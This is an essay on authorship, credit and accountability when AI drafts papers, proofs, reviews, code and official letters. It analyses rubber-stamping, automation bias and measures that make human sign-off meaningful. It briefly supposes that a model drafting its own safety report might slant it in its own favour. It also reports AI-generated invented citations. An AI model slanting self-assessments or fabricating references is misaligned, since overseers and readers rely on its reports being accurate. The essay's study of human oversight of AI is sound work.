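In many fields, the head of the laboratory is listed as an author on a paper and may have chosen the question, guided the project and vouched for the result without writing a word. Hurshman et al. (2025), in *Authorship without writing*, argue that a person who uses an AI can be in a similar position and, under specific conditions, can legitimately be the author of a paper even if the AI wrote the complete draft. If journals don't accept this, they should revise their criteria, since those criteria already allow senior authors who wrote nothing.

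This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that authors have to write the sentences, but it is less convincing about vouching. The professor running the painkiller trial relies on a nurse who recorded the pain scores and a postdoc who did the statistics. If a reader doubts a number, the professor can ask the postdoc, who may remember leaving out two patients because they were taking other drugs. The postdoc would also risk his career by inventing data. ICMJE's rules depend on colleagues like him. They require an author to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts, and to have confidence in the integrity of their contributions.

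Suppose an AI did the statistics instead. The professor can't count on it to explain its choices any better than the engineer's drafting software could, and it has no career to lose. She is like a senior author whose whole team has resigned and left her their notebooks. The notebooks might be excellent, and she can rerun the analysis. So the analogy is fairly good for work that somebody can redo, but poor for work where readers depend on the honesty of whoever was there.

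A critic could also accept that the criteria need revising and conclude that some senior authors shouldn't be authors either. ICMJE already refuses authorship to people who provided only "general supervision of a research group". Someone who types a one-line prompt and signs the resulting paper looks more like such a supervisor than like a scientist who argued with her team about every figure.

### More blame than credit

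Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp, who later helped propose the senior-author analogy, argued with colleagues in 2023 that generative AI creates an asymmetry between credit and blame. Someone who produces a good text with an AI deserves less credit than if she had written it herself, because it took less skill and effort. But if the text is false or harmful, she can deserve just as much blame, because she could have checked it.

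Credit and blame depend on different things. The professor earns credit for what she contributed, but she can be at fault for a mistake she didn't make if it was her job to catch it. The lawyers in Kansas who never looked at the briefs they signed would have deserved no praise even if the briefs had been brilliant.

The public seems to draw a similar distinction. Earp and colleagues later asked roughly 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge someone who had used an AI. Participants generally gave more credit if the AI had been trained on that person's earlier writing, but this mostly didn't change how much they blamed the person for a harmful text.

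A person who uses an AI to write a paper may be fully responsible for it and deserve hardly any credit, which is a problem for the analogy with senior authors. Senior authors often get a great deal of credit, including prizes, for work that other people did. If directing an AI is like running a laboratory, AI users should presumably get that kind of credit too. ICMJE reserves authorship for people who both deserve credit and can take responsibility, which made sense when the same people usually did both.

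Credit also becomes harder to divide between rivals. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that a doctoral student at MIT and two University of California cryptographers used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways. Two teams that solve a problem separately usually each get credit for discovering the answer, but it is less clear that they should if both got much of it from the same model.

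### Two theorems and two bylines

On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Computer scientists already had a method whose running time grew almost in proportion to the size of the network, and another that made random choices and ran in exact proportion. For decades, nobody had known whether a method could run in exact proportion without randomness.

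In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes three authors' disclosure that the main ideas in their solution were "entirely generated by AI", specifically the model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

Nine days later Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. If you rotate a ball, the line through its poles stays where it is. Mathematicians had long asked whether something similar must happen in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with well-defined lengths and angles. They wanted to know whether every suitably well-behaved linear transformation of such a space keeps some smaller closed part of it within itself, apart from the single point zero. The paper shows that the answer is no by giving a transformation that doesn't. Antipov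 (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long. Claude's name is on it. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

So the people involved did much the same things in both cases, but three of them signed the first paper and none signed the second. Both papers are open about where the ideas came from. A reader who finds a gap in the spanning tree paper can write to Khanna, Putterman or Song, who have staked their reputations on having checked it. A reader of the second paper, which carries Claude's name, has nobody comparable to write to, since it is doubtful whether current models can answer for a claim. She could write to Anthropic, which released the paper and could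 withdraw it, but the company would be answering more as a publisher than as an author.

No journal that follows COPE could print the second paper with that byline. Someone at Anthropic would have to sign, and it isn't clear that anyone there did enough to qualify as an author. If ICMJE's conditions applied to mathematics, it is doubtful that confirming an argument and improving its presentation would count as a "substantial contribution". Khanna and his colleagues have a slightly better case, because simplifying a difficult proof can be real mathematical work.

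Khanna and his colleagues' arrangement seems better for most papers. They credit the AI for the ideas in a statement and put their own names on the paper, so readers know whom to question. But the lack of a human signer does less harm in Anthropic's case than it would almost anywhere else in science.

### What nobody has to vouch for

Anthropic released its paper with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Writing such a version is called formalising, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes as converting the reasoning into a form that computers can check automatically. The writer, human or AI, sets out the theorem and every step of its proof. A fairly small program called a kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and what the kernel has already accepted. The check doesn't depend on whether the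 writer is honest or competent, or has beliefs at all. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, which nobody is going to read in full or needs to in order to know that the theorem is true.

Go Check Yourself rebuilt the invariant subspace proof from its source files and ran it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. The proof had no missing steps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. The auditors also tested a false version of the theorem, made by removing the word "closed", and Lean rejected it.

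A respected mathematician's signature would have been much weaker evidence than the machine-checked proof. In 2023 Per Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper claiming the opposite, that every such transformation keeps a smaller closed part within itself. Enflo was highly credible because he had solved a related problem decades earlier. Both men met every ICMJE requirement for accountability, but the proof shows that both were wrong.

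A reader still has to know that the formal theorem is the one people were asking about. In the 1980s Enflo and another mathematician, C. J. Read, had found transformations of the required kind in Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces. If the Lean version had been about Banach spaces, the proof would have been correct but the result would have been about 40 years old. Go Check Yourself unpacked each definition to confirm that the theorem concerned Hilbert spaces. This takes much less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who understands both Lean and the problem.

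A person can get a proof from an AI without understanding the problem. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Dmitriy Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to formalise a theorem from his second cousin's paper on financial mathematics, a field he calls himself "quite clueless" about. Three weeks and more than 100,000 lines later, he had a finished proof in Isabelle, a system similar to Lean. He can say that a checker accepted it. But the theorem's statement is complicated, and he is badly placed to judge whether the formal version means the same as his cousin's.

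A checker also leaves most of the other claims in a paper untouched:

| Claim | What a reader can use instead of the author's word |
| --- | --- |
| The theorem follows from the axioms | A proof checker |
| The formal theorem is the problem people were asking about | Someone who knows both well |
| An earlier paper proved a result that this one uses | The earlier paper |
| Forty patients took the drug and reported these pain scores | Hospital records, or a new trial |
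| We chose our analysis before we saw the data | A dated plan, if the authors filed one |
| The result is important | Only other people's judgement |

The claims about patients and methods are first-person reports, like "I inspected the bridge on Tuesday". If the professor asks an AI to write up the trial from rough notes, it may add the standard sentence that a computer assigned patients to groups at random. She has to know whether that happened. ICMJE requires authors to describe in the methods section how they used AI to collect or analyse data. This disclosure helps readers see which parts to question, but someone still has to have been present for the work or have asked the people who were.

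Mathematics has claims of this softer kind too. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help and thought its citations were "often irrelevant and confusing". The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't explain why the method works where earlier ones failed, or show whether a cited paper is relevant.

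### Citations that don't exist

Some citations refer to work that doesn't exist. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, said it had checked more than 4,800 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and found about 100 invented citations in just over 50 of them. That is about 1% of the papers, and each had already passed several reviewers.

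The organisers replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. This is true, but an invented citation is itself a false assertion, as it was in Buchalter's brief. A citation is one of the easiest claims in a paper to check. An author who let an invented one through probably didn't look up the source, and a reader may reasonably wonder what else he didn't check. She has no equally quick way to check his own measurements.

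### Asking authors to explain themselves

STOC is a leading conference on theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says the committee worried that people could now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or why they mattered. The committee feared that these people would then give talks and be unable to answer basic questions.

The STOC committee decided to let authors and reviewers use AI, and to test whether authors could stand behind their papers. For the 2027 conference, authors no longer submit anonymously, the organisers post every submission publicly, and nobody may put their name to more than five. All listed authors must be human and are fully responsible for the contents.

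STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require each submission to include a video of about 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the work. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides or edit the recording, but a person has to give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk. These rules make sense because STOC wants researchers to learn from each other as well as to find out which theorems are true, and they can't learn much from an author who doesn't know why the proof works.

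The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without the new rules. STOC listed 1,665. Watching every video once would take 555 to 830 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is manageable, but reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and the committee expects them to be most useful when someone suspects that the authors don't understand an AI-generated paper.

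A video is also an imperfect test of whether an author can answer questions, because viewers can't ask him any. He could have an AI explain the proof to him and then repeat the explanation on camera. He would probably learn something by doing this, and a reviewer might notice if he stumbled over the central idea, but his co-authors wouldn't have to appear.

Universities have a similar problem when they hire people. Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty has proposed two guidelines. Hiring committees should consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, along with any number of earlier ones, and they should test how thoroughly the candidate understands them. They might do this with a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a board, which is a better test than a video because the audience can interrupt. The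 limit of three gives candidates less reason to generate a dozen papers they couldn't explain. Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European hiring committees and funding agencies already judge applicants on a few papers the applicants choose.

Fortnow doubts that disclosure will help much. Once committees use disclosures to judge candidates, he expects people to word them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly. The statement by Khanna and his colleagues is unusually frank, but a student looking for a first job would risk more by writing "minimal human intellectual intervention". Committees could once have asked for recommendation letters to learn what a candidate had contributed, but Fortnow notes that many letters now seem to be AI-generated too. One of his readers said he would ignore any letter he could tell was written by AI, because he would assume the recommender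 didn't think the candidate was worth recommending. That seems unfair to a candidate whose supervisor used AI only because they were busy.

Fortnow also suggests that an AI could interview candidates about their own papers, which it would have time to read. He suspects departments would feel queasy about this.

### Reviews that nobody wrote

Peer reviewers are usually anonymous to authors, but editors know who they are. By submitting a review, an expert tells the editor that he or she has read the paper and formed a view of it. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, another company that sells detection software, analysed about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. It estimated that AI had written 21% of them entirely. Such software makes mistakes, but the estimate would have to be far too high for the problem to be small. Pressure on reviewers has grown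 since then, because ICLR's submissions rose from about 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027, according to STOC's committee.

These reviews may not have been bad. In *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”*, Jones (2026) reports that two Harvard professors now consider AI reviews better than the best human ones by every measure. One of them had set out to prove the value of human reviews. If they are right, authors might get more useful comments from an AI than from a tired colleague who skims the paper.

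Even so, a reviewer who submits an AI's report as his own misleads the editor about what she is getting. If all three of her reviewers paste in reports from the same model, she has one opinion but thinks she has three, much like the reader of the two engineers' letters about bearings. She would do better to ask the AI herself, because then she would know she had only one.

STOC lets reviewers use AI to check proofs and look for earlier work, but expects them to judge the paper themselves and to describe in the review how they used AI. Posting submissions publicly removes a common objection that a reviewer who gives a paper to a chatbot may breach its authors' confidence. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) predicted that once computers could verify proofs, referees would spend less time checking them and more time deciding whether a result deserved publication. Editors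 most need to know whose judgement they are reading when a review addresses that second question.

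## When does human sign-off stop being a check on AI output?

A referee who submits an AI's review without reading the paper is falsely telling the editor that he has read it. People who approve AI drafts can likewise give the false impression that they have checked them.

Suppose the county buys software that drafts all its letters, and the engineer must click a button marked "Reviewed and approved" before each one goes out. Her click is a sign-off, a recorded approval under her name. By clicking, she tells the county that she reviewed the letter and that it is acceptable. This is a separate assertion from those in the letter, such as the statement to residents that the bridge is safe.

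If she clicks without reading, she is rubber-stamping, which means approving a draft without a review that could have led her to refuse or change it. Even if the bridge is safe and residents get a true letter, the record of her approval is false, and other people rely on it. An auditor may count it as a safeguard. Her boss may see 500 approvals with no refusals and conclude that the software is ready for more dangerous work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that developers commonly train models on human feedback, so careless oversight could also affect later models.

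If someone signs an AI-drafted letter about a bridge without opening it, she isn't lying about the bridge, because she hasn't read what the letter says about it. But she knows she didn't open it. If she noticed that the button she clicked was labeled as confirming her review, she lied about the review, even if every word of the letter is true. Many cases are less clear, because "reviewed" is vague and someone who skimmed a letter may sincerely think she reviewed it.

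*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) states that all the Claude output used in the project, both code and text, "was reviewed and approved by the authors". It also discloses that Claude helped the first author understand the code Claude had written, and that Claude checked this code against the manuscript. There is no reason to doubt the sign-off, but readers can't tell how much of the review depended on Claude's explanations.

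Some sign-offs claim less than others. Clicking a button marked "Send" only gives permission, which isn't a claim that could be false. But an organisation can collect permissions and present them as reviews. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title, by analogy with greenwashing, to describe talk of a "human in the loop" that makes a system sound safe without examining what the human does.

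### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the software drafts 100 letters and five contain a serious error. Reviewers correct a third of the errors, as the doctors in Biro's simulation did, so about 3.3 go out signed. In general:

> errors sent out = volume × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The county then installs better software, which makes a serious error in only one of every 100 letters. Reviewers relax and catch a tenth of the errors. Because drafting now takes so little effort, the county also starts sending ten times as many letters.

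| | Drafts | Error rate | Catch rate | Errors sent out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old software | 100 | 5% | One third | 3.3 |
| Better software | 100 | 1% | One tenth | 0.9 |
| Better software, more letters | 1,000 | 1% | One tenth | 9 |

Each resident is better off with the new software, since her letter now has a 0.9% chance of containing a serious error instead of 3.3%. But the county sends out nearly three times as many faulty letters as it did at the start. Most of the increase comes from the county sending more letters, since 6.7 faulty ones would still have gone out if reviewers had kept catching a third of the errors.

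The engineer's signature also means less than it did. Review used to lower the risk from 5% to 3.3%, and now lowers it from 1% to 0.9%. Almost all of the letter's reliability comes from the software, though the signature looks the same as before.

It may even be sensible for her to relax. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs the minutes she spends checking against the minutes that somebody will lose if an error gets out. The longer she looks, the likelier she is to find an error, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. In one of his examples, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that gets out costs 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if the software's error rate is above a threshold:

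> 5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

When the software's error rate is above the threshold, a reviewer who knows that rate stops checking at the point where 0.85% of drafts still get through with errors, however good the software is. With these costs, the engineer should spend about nine minutes on each letter from the old software and catch 83% of the errors. With the new software, she should spend less than a minute on each letter and catch about 15%, close to the tenth in the table. So in this model better software saves her time but doesn't reduce the share of faulty letters, until it is so good that she should stop checking.

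Suppose, in the model, that the software errs in more than 8.5% of drafts and the reviewer thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does. She saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. After counting the time someone spends dealing with those errors, her mistake wastes a net 33.5 minutes per draft, compared with about seven if she had overestimated the error rate tenfold. But someone else usually spends the 600 minutes that each missed error takes, so a reviewer who thinks only about her own time will check too little. And if an error could put a bus on an unsafe bridge, 600 minutes greatly understates the harm, and even a 1% error rate is too high for her to relax her checking.

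### Why people miss errors

The best-known explanation is automation bias. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) defines it as excessive trust in automated output, often to save mental effort. It can lead people to accept an AI's errors and to overlook problems because the AI didn't raise them. A related bias is anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. People reviewing AI drafts nearly always see the AI's answer first.

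Fluent text makes this worse. According to *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026), academic reviewers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought. If the deputy rushed a letter, the engineer might be able to tell from a typo or a missing date. But an AI's wrong date appears in the same tidy paragraph as its right ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or just the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

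Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. With the new software, the engineer reads 100 letters on average for each serious error, and she gets no reward for reading the other 99 carefully. Her skills may also fade, because the more a system does by itself, the less practised its operator is when she has to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

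Time also limits how well a person can check AI output. An engineer who approves 100 letters in an eight-hour day has just under five minutes for each, but only about 29 seconds if she approves 1,000.

Lijo tested part of his model on AI reviewers, which checked briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. This shows how false confidence can affect a reviewer that weighs costs, but Lijo notes that it isn't direct evidence about people.

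Lijo also discusses an experiment in which researchers gave consultants a task chosen because the AI would handle it badly. Consultants with the AI were faster than those without it, but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may not have thought an experiment was worth much checking, and Lijo says we can't tell which from the published data. Knowing that an AI makes mistakes also doesn't seem to be enough. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and concludes that helping such judges is far from simple.

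*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer can check a citation in an AI's draft, but nothing in the draft points to an important case that the AI left out, so she can find it only by redoing the research. This may be true of legal research, but it isn't true of every draft. The doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as plain errors, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes, although they missed most of both. They could compare the draft with a short message from the patient, whereas a lawyer would have to compare hers with all the case law.

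### What happened to code review

Software companies keep better records of review than county offices do. A programmer who wants to change a product usually submits a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or send back. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests at a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 their output had nearly doubled, and AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

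The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages don't show that the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 at the start, there were about 310 by the end. The number that got a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that got no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

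The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approves silently may have read good code carefully and had nothing to add, but the study didn't measure reading time. Pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than other code and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval, which is some evidence that reviewers weren't simply approving AI code without scrutiny.

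The share of changes that programmers later had to reverse fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn, however, that reversals don't capture hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. Even at a steady error rate, total errors rise with volume. Pull requests per developer increased 1.8-fold, and reversals per developer increased 1.4-fold.

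The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. If so, the company lost little by having people review less, but a manager who reads "approved" next to a colleague's name should know whether the colleague or an automated reviewer did the checking.

Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, but that figure doesn't measure human checking. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) explains that DeepMind counted a change as fully autonomous if the AI made it with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. A programmer who gave five instructions and never read the result would therefore be in the 88%, while one who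 gave a single instruction and then read every line would presumably be in the other 12%.

The 88% figure comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which the company assesses the safety of its own model. Sign-off is awkward for reports like this because if a model drafted part of one, it would be describing itself, and a reviewer would need to watch for mistakes in its favour. There is little public evidence on whether AI drafts such reports. Dragan and Popa put their names to Google's accompanying blog post about the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), so readers at least know whom to ask about the post.

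### Who takes the blame

When an approved draft causes harm, the approval record identifies one person, even if that person had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having little control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

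One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. The pilots had to take over suddenly from the automation, which people do badly, and two of them had little experience of flying without it. But under the certification rules the autopilot hadn't malfunctioned, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Press coverage soon turned to the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and brake. She may have been looking at her phone, so she wasn't blameless, but Elish doubts it was reasonable to expect anyone to do that job well.

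Elish also mentions a 2015 Tesla proposal for drivers to "sign off" on a lane change by clicking the turn signal. The engineer's button could work in much the same way. If the county gives her 29 seconds per letter and one letter reopens an unsafe bridge, the log will record that she approved it, but not who bought the software or set the quota.

People may check AI output more carefully when they know they will be liable for it, but liability doesn't guarantee that they check. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) reports that people in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses described checking AI output particularly when someone outside the business would hold them to account for it, and not just because they distrusted AI in general. They were describing their own habits, though, and the head of a small firm can usually decide how long to spend on a document. The five Kansas lawyers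 who signed briefs with invented citations didn't check them, even though they were clearly liable.

I think the reply is right about people who can act on their liability. If the engineer has the inspection records, enough time and the authority to refuse, it is fair to blame her for signing a bad letter, and knowing she can be blamed will probably make her more careful. If she lacks any of these, making her liable mostly just determines who gets blamed. The blame should then go largely to whoever gave her 1,000 letters a day. Elish wouldn't necessarily disagree, since she writes about how the public assigns blame, and she accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable.

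*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that an organisation can't get the full time savings of general-purpose AI and still have people exercise real judgement over the same work. That seems right for work that takes as long to check as to do, such as deciding what a pile of evidence shows. But the engineer can check an inspection date in a minute, even if the letter would have taken her an hour to write.

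### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for assessing job applicants or asylum claims, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

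Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This partly answers Elish, because an employer who allows 29 seconds per case gives the overseer little support.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. An overseer who is able to reject an output may also never consider doing so. An immigration officer with full training and authority could still approve every draft refusal unread.

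These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Software that drafts routine letters about bridges probably won't count as high-risk.

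### Making a signature show something

*LAAF* (2026) distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and reasoning. The two look the same from outside, so a good remedy for rubber-stamping would require the signer to make a claim that others could prove false, or to show something she could hardly show without checking.

The county could start by changing the button from "Reviewed and approved" to specific claims, such as "I compared the inspection date with the log." The British tax tribunal asked Elden for something similar, and California's SB 524 makes police officers verify that the facts in a report are true. A specific statement is harder to make carelessly and easier to disprove. But people soon learn to tick boxes without reading them, so it would be better to make the engineer type in the number of the log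 entry, if the draft doesn't contain it. To catch omissions, she could list what the letter needs to mention before she sees the draft, which would also protect her against anchoring. That takes longer, so it makes sense only for important letters.

Keeping drafts lets others see what she changed. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a tool for software requirements that records how a reviewer works with the AI's suggestions before she submits a final version. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) proposes a five-level scale for human authority over AI-assisted work, and reserves the top level for cases with documented decisions to reject or revise. A record of such decisions is a good test of whether the engineer is checking if you know roughly how often the software is wrong. If it makes 50 serious errors in 1,000 drafts and she has never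 changed anything, she isn't checking. If she has made changes, an auditor would still have to look at what they were, as with Utah's 10% minimum for police reports.

The county can measure the engineer's catch rate directly by planting errors in her drafts. If it plants 20 over a year and she catches seven, her catch rate is about 35%, although with so few errors it could plausibly be from 15% to 59%. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may help her stay alert. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real mistakes, such as a wrong date, rather than obvious absurdities like the squirrel spies that Utah's police have to delete. The system must also stop any she misses from reaching residents.

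A limit on how many letters a person can sign makes her claim to have checked them believable, though it doesn't show that she checked any particular one. Nobody will believe that one person carefully reviewed 1,000 letters in a day. Mitchell and colleagues suggest other ways to protect overseers' attention, including rotating them, training them to notice fatigue and making sure they keep practising the underlying work. These could help overseers catch more errors, but they don't give an outsider any evidence about a particular signature.

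Thoroughly checking a random sample may be the best option for large numbers of routine letters, but it isn't enough for a letter that could get someone killed. If the engineer skims all 1,000 letters and catches one of the ten errors, nine go out. If she picks 100 at random, checks them thoroughly and corrects every error she finds, nine still go out on average. But the county can then truthfully say that she checked 100 letters, and it learns how often the software is wrong. It takes a lot of checking to justify stopping altogether. In Lijo's example, the reviewer would need 352 checked drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. She'd have to start again if the county changed the software or gave it a new kind of letter.

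The county could also question the signer, which is a more direct check than STOC's videos. A colleague would pick one of last week's letters at random and ask the engineer how she knew the bridge was safe and what the inspection found. This takes a few minutes and is hard to bluff. An engineer who knows the bridge well might pass without having opened the letter, so the colleague should also ask what the letter said.

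For some letters, none of this will be worth the effort. If the software is nearly always right about bin collections and a mistake means a resident misses one pickup, the county could remove the approval button and print at the bottom of the letter, "Nobody checked this letter before we sent it. If something looks wrong, please call us."
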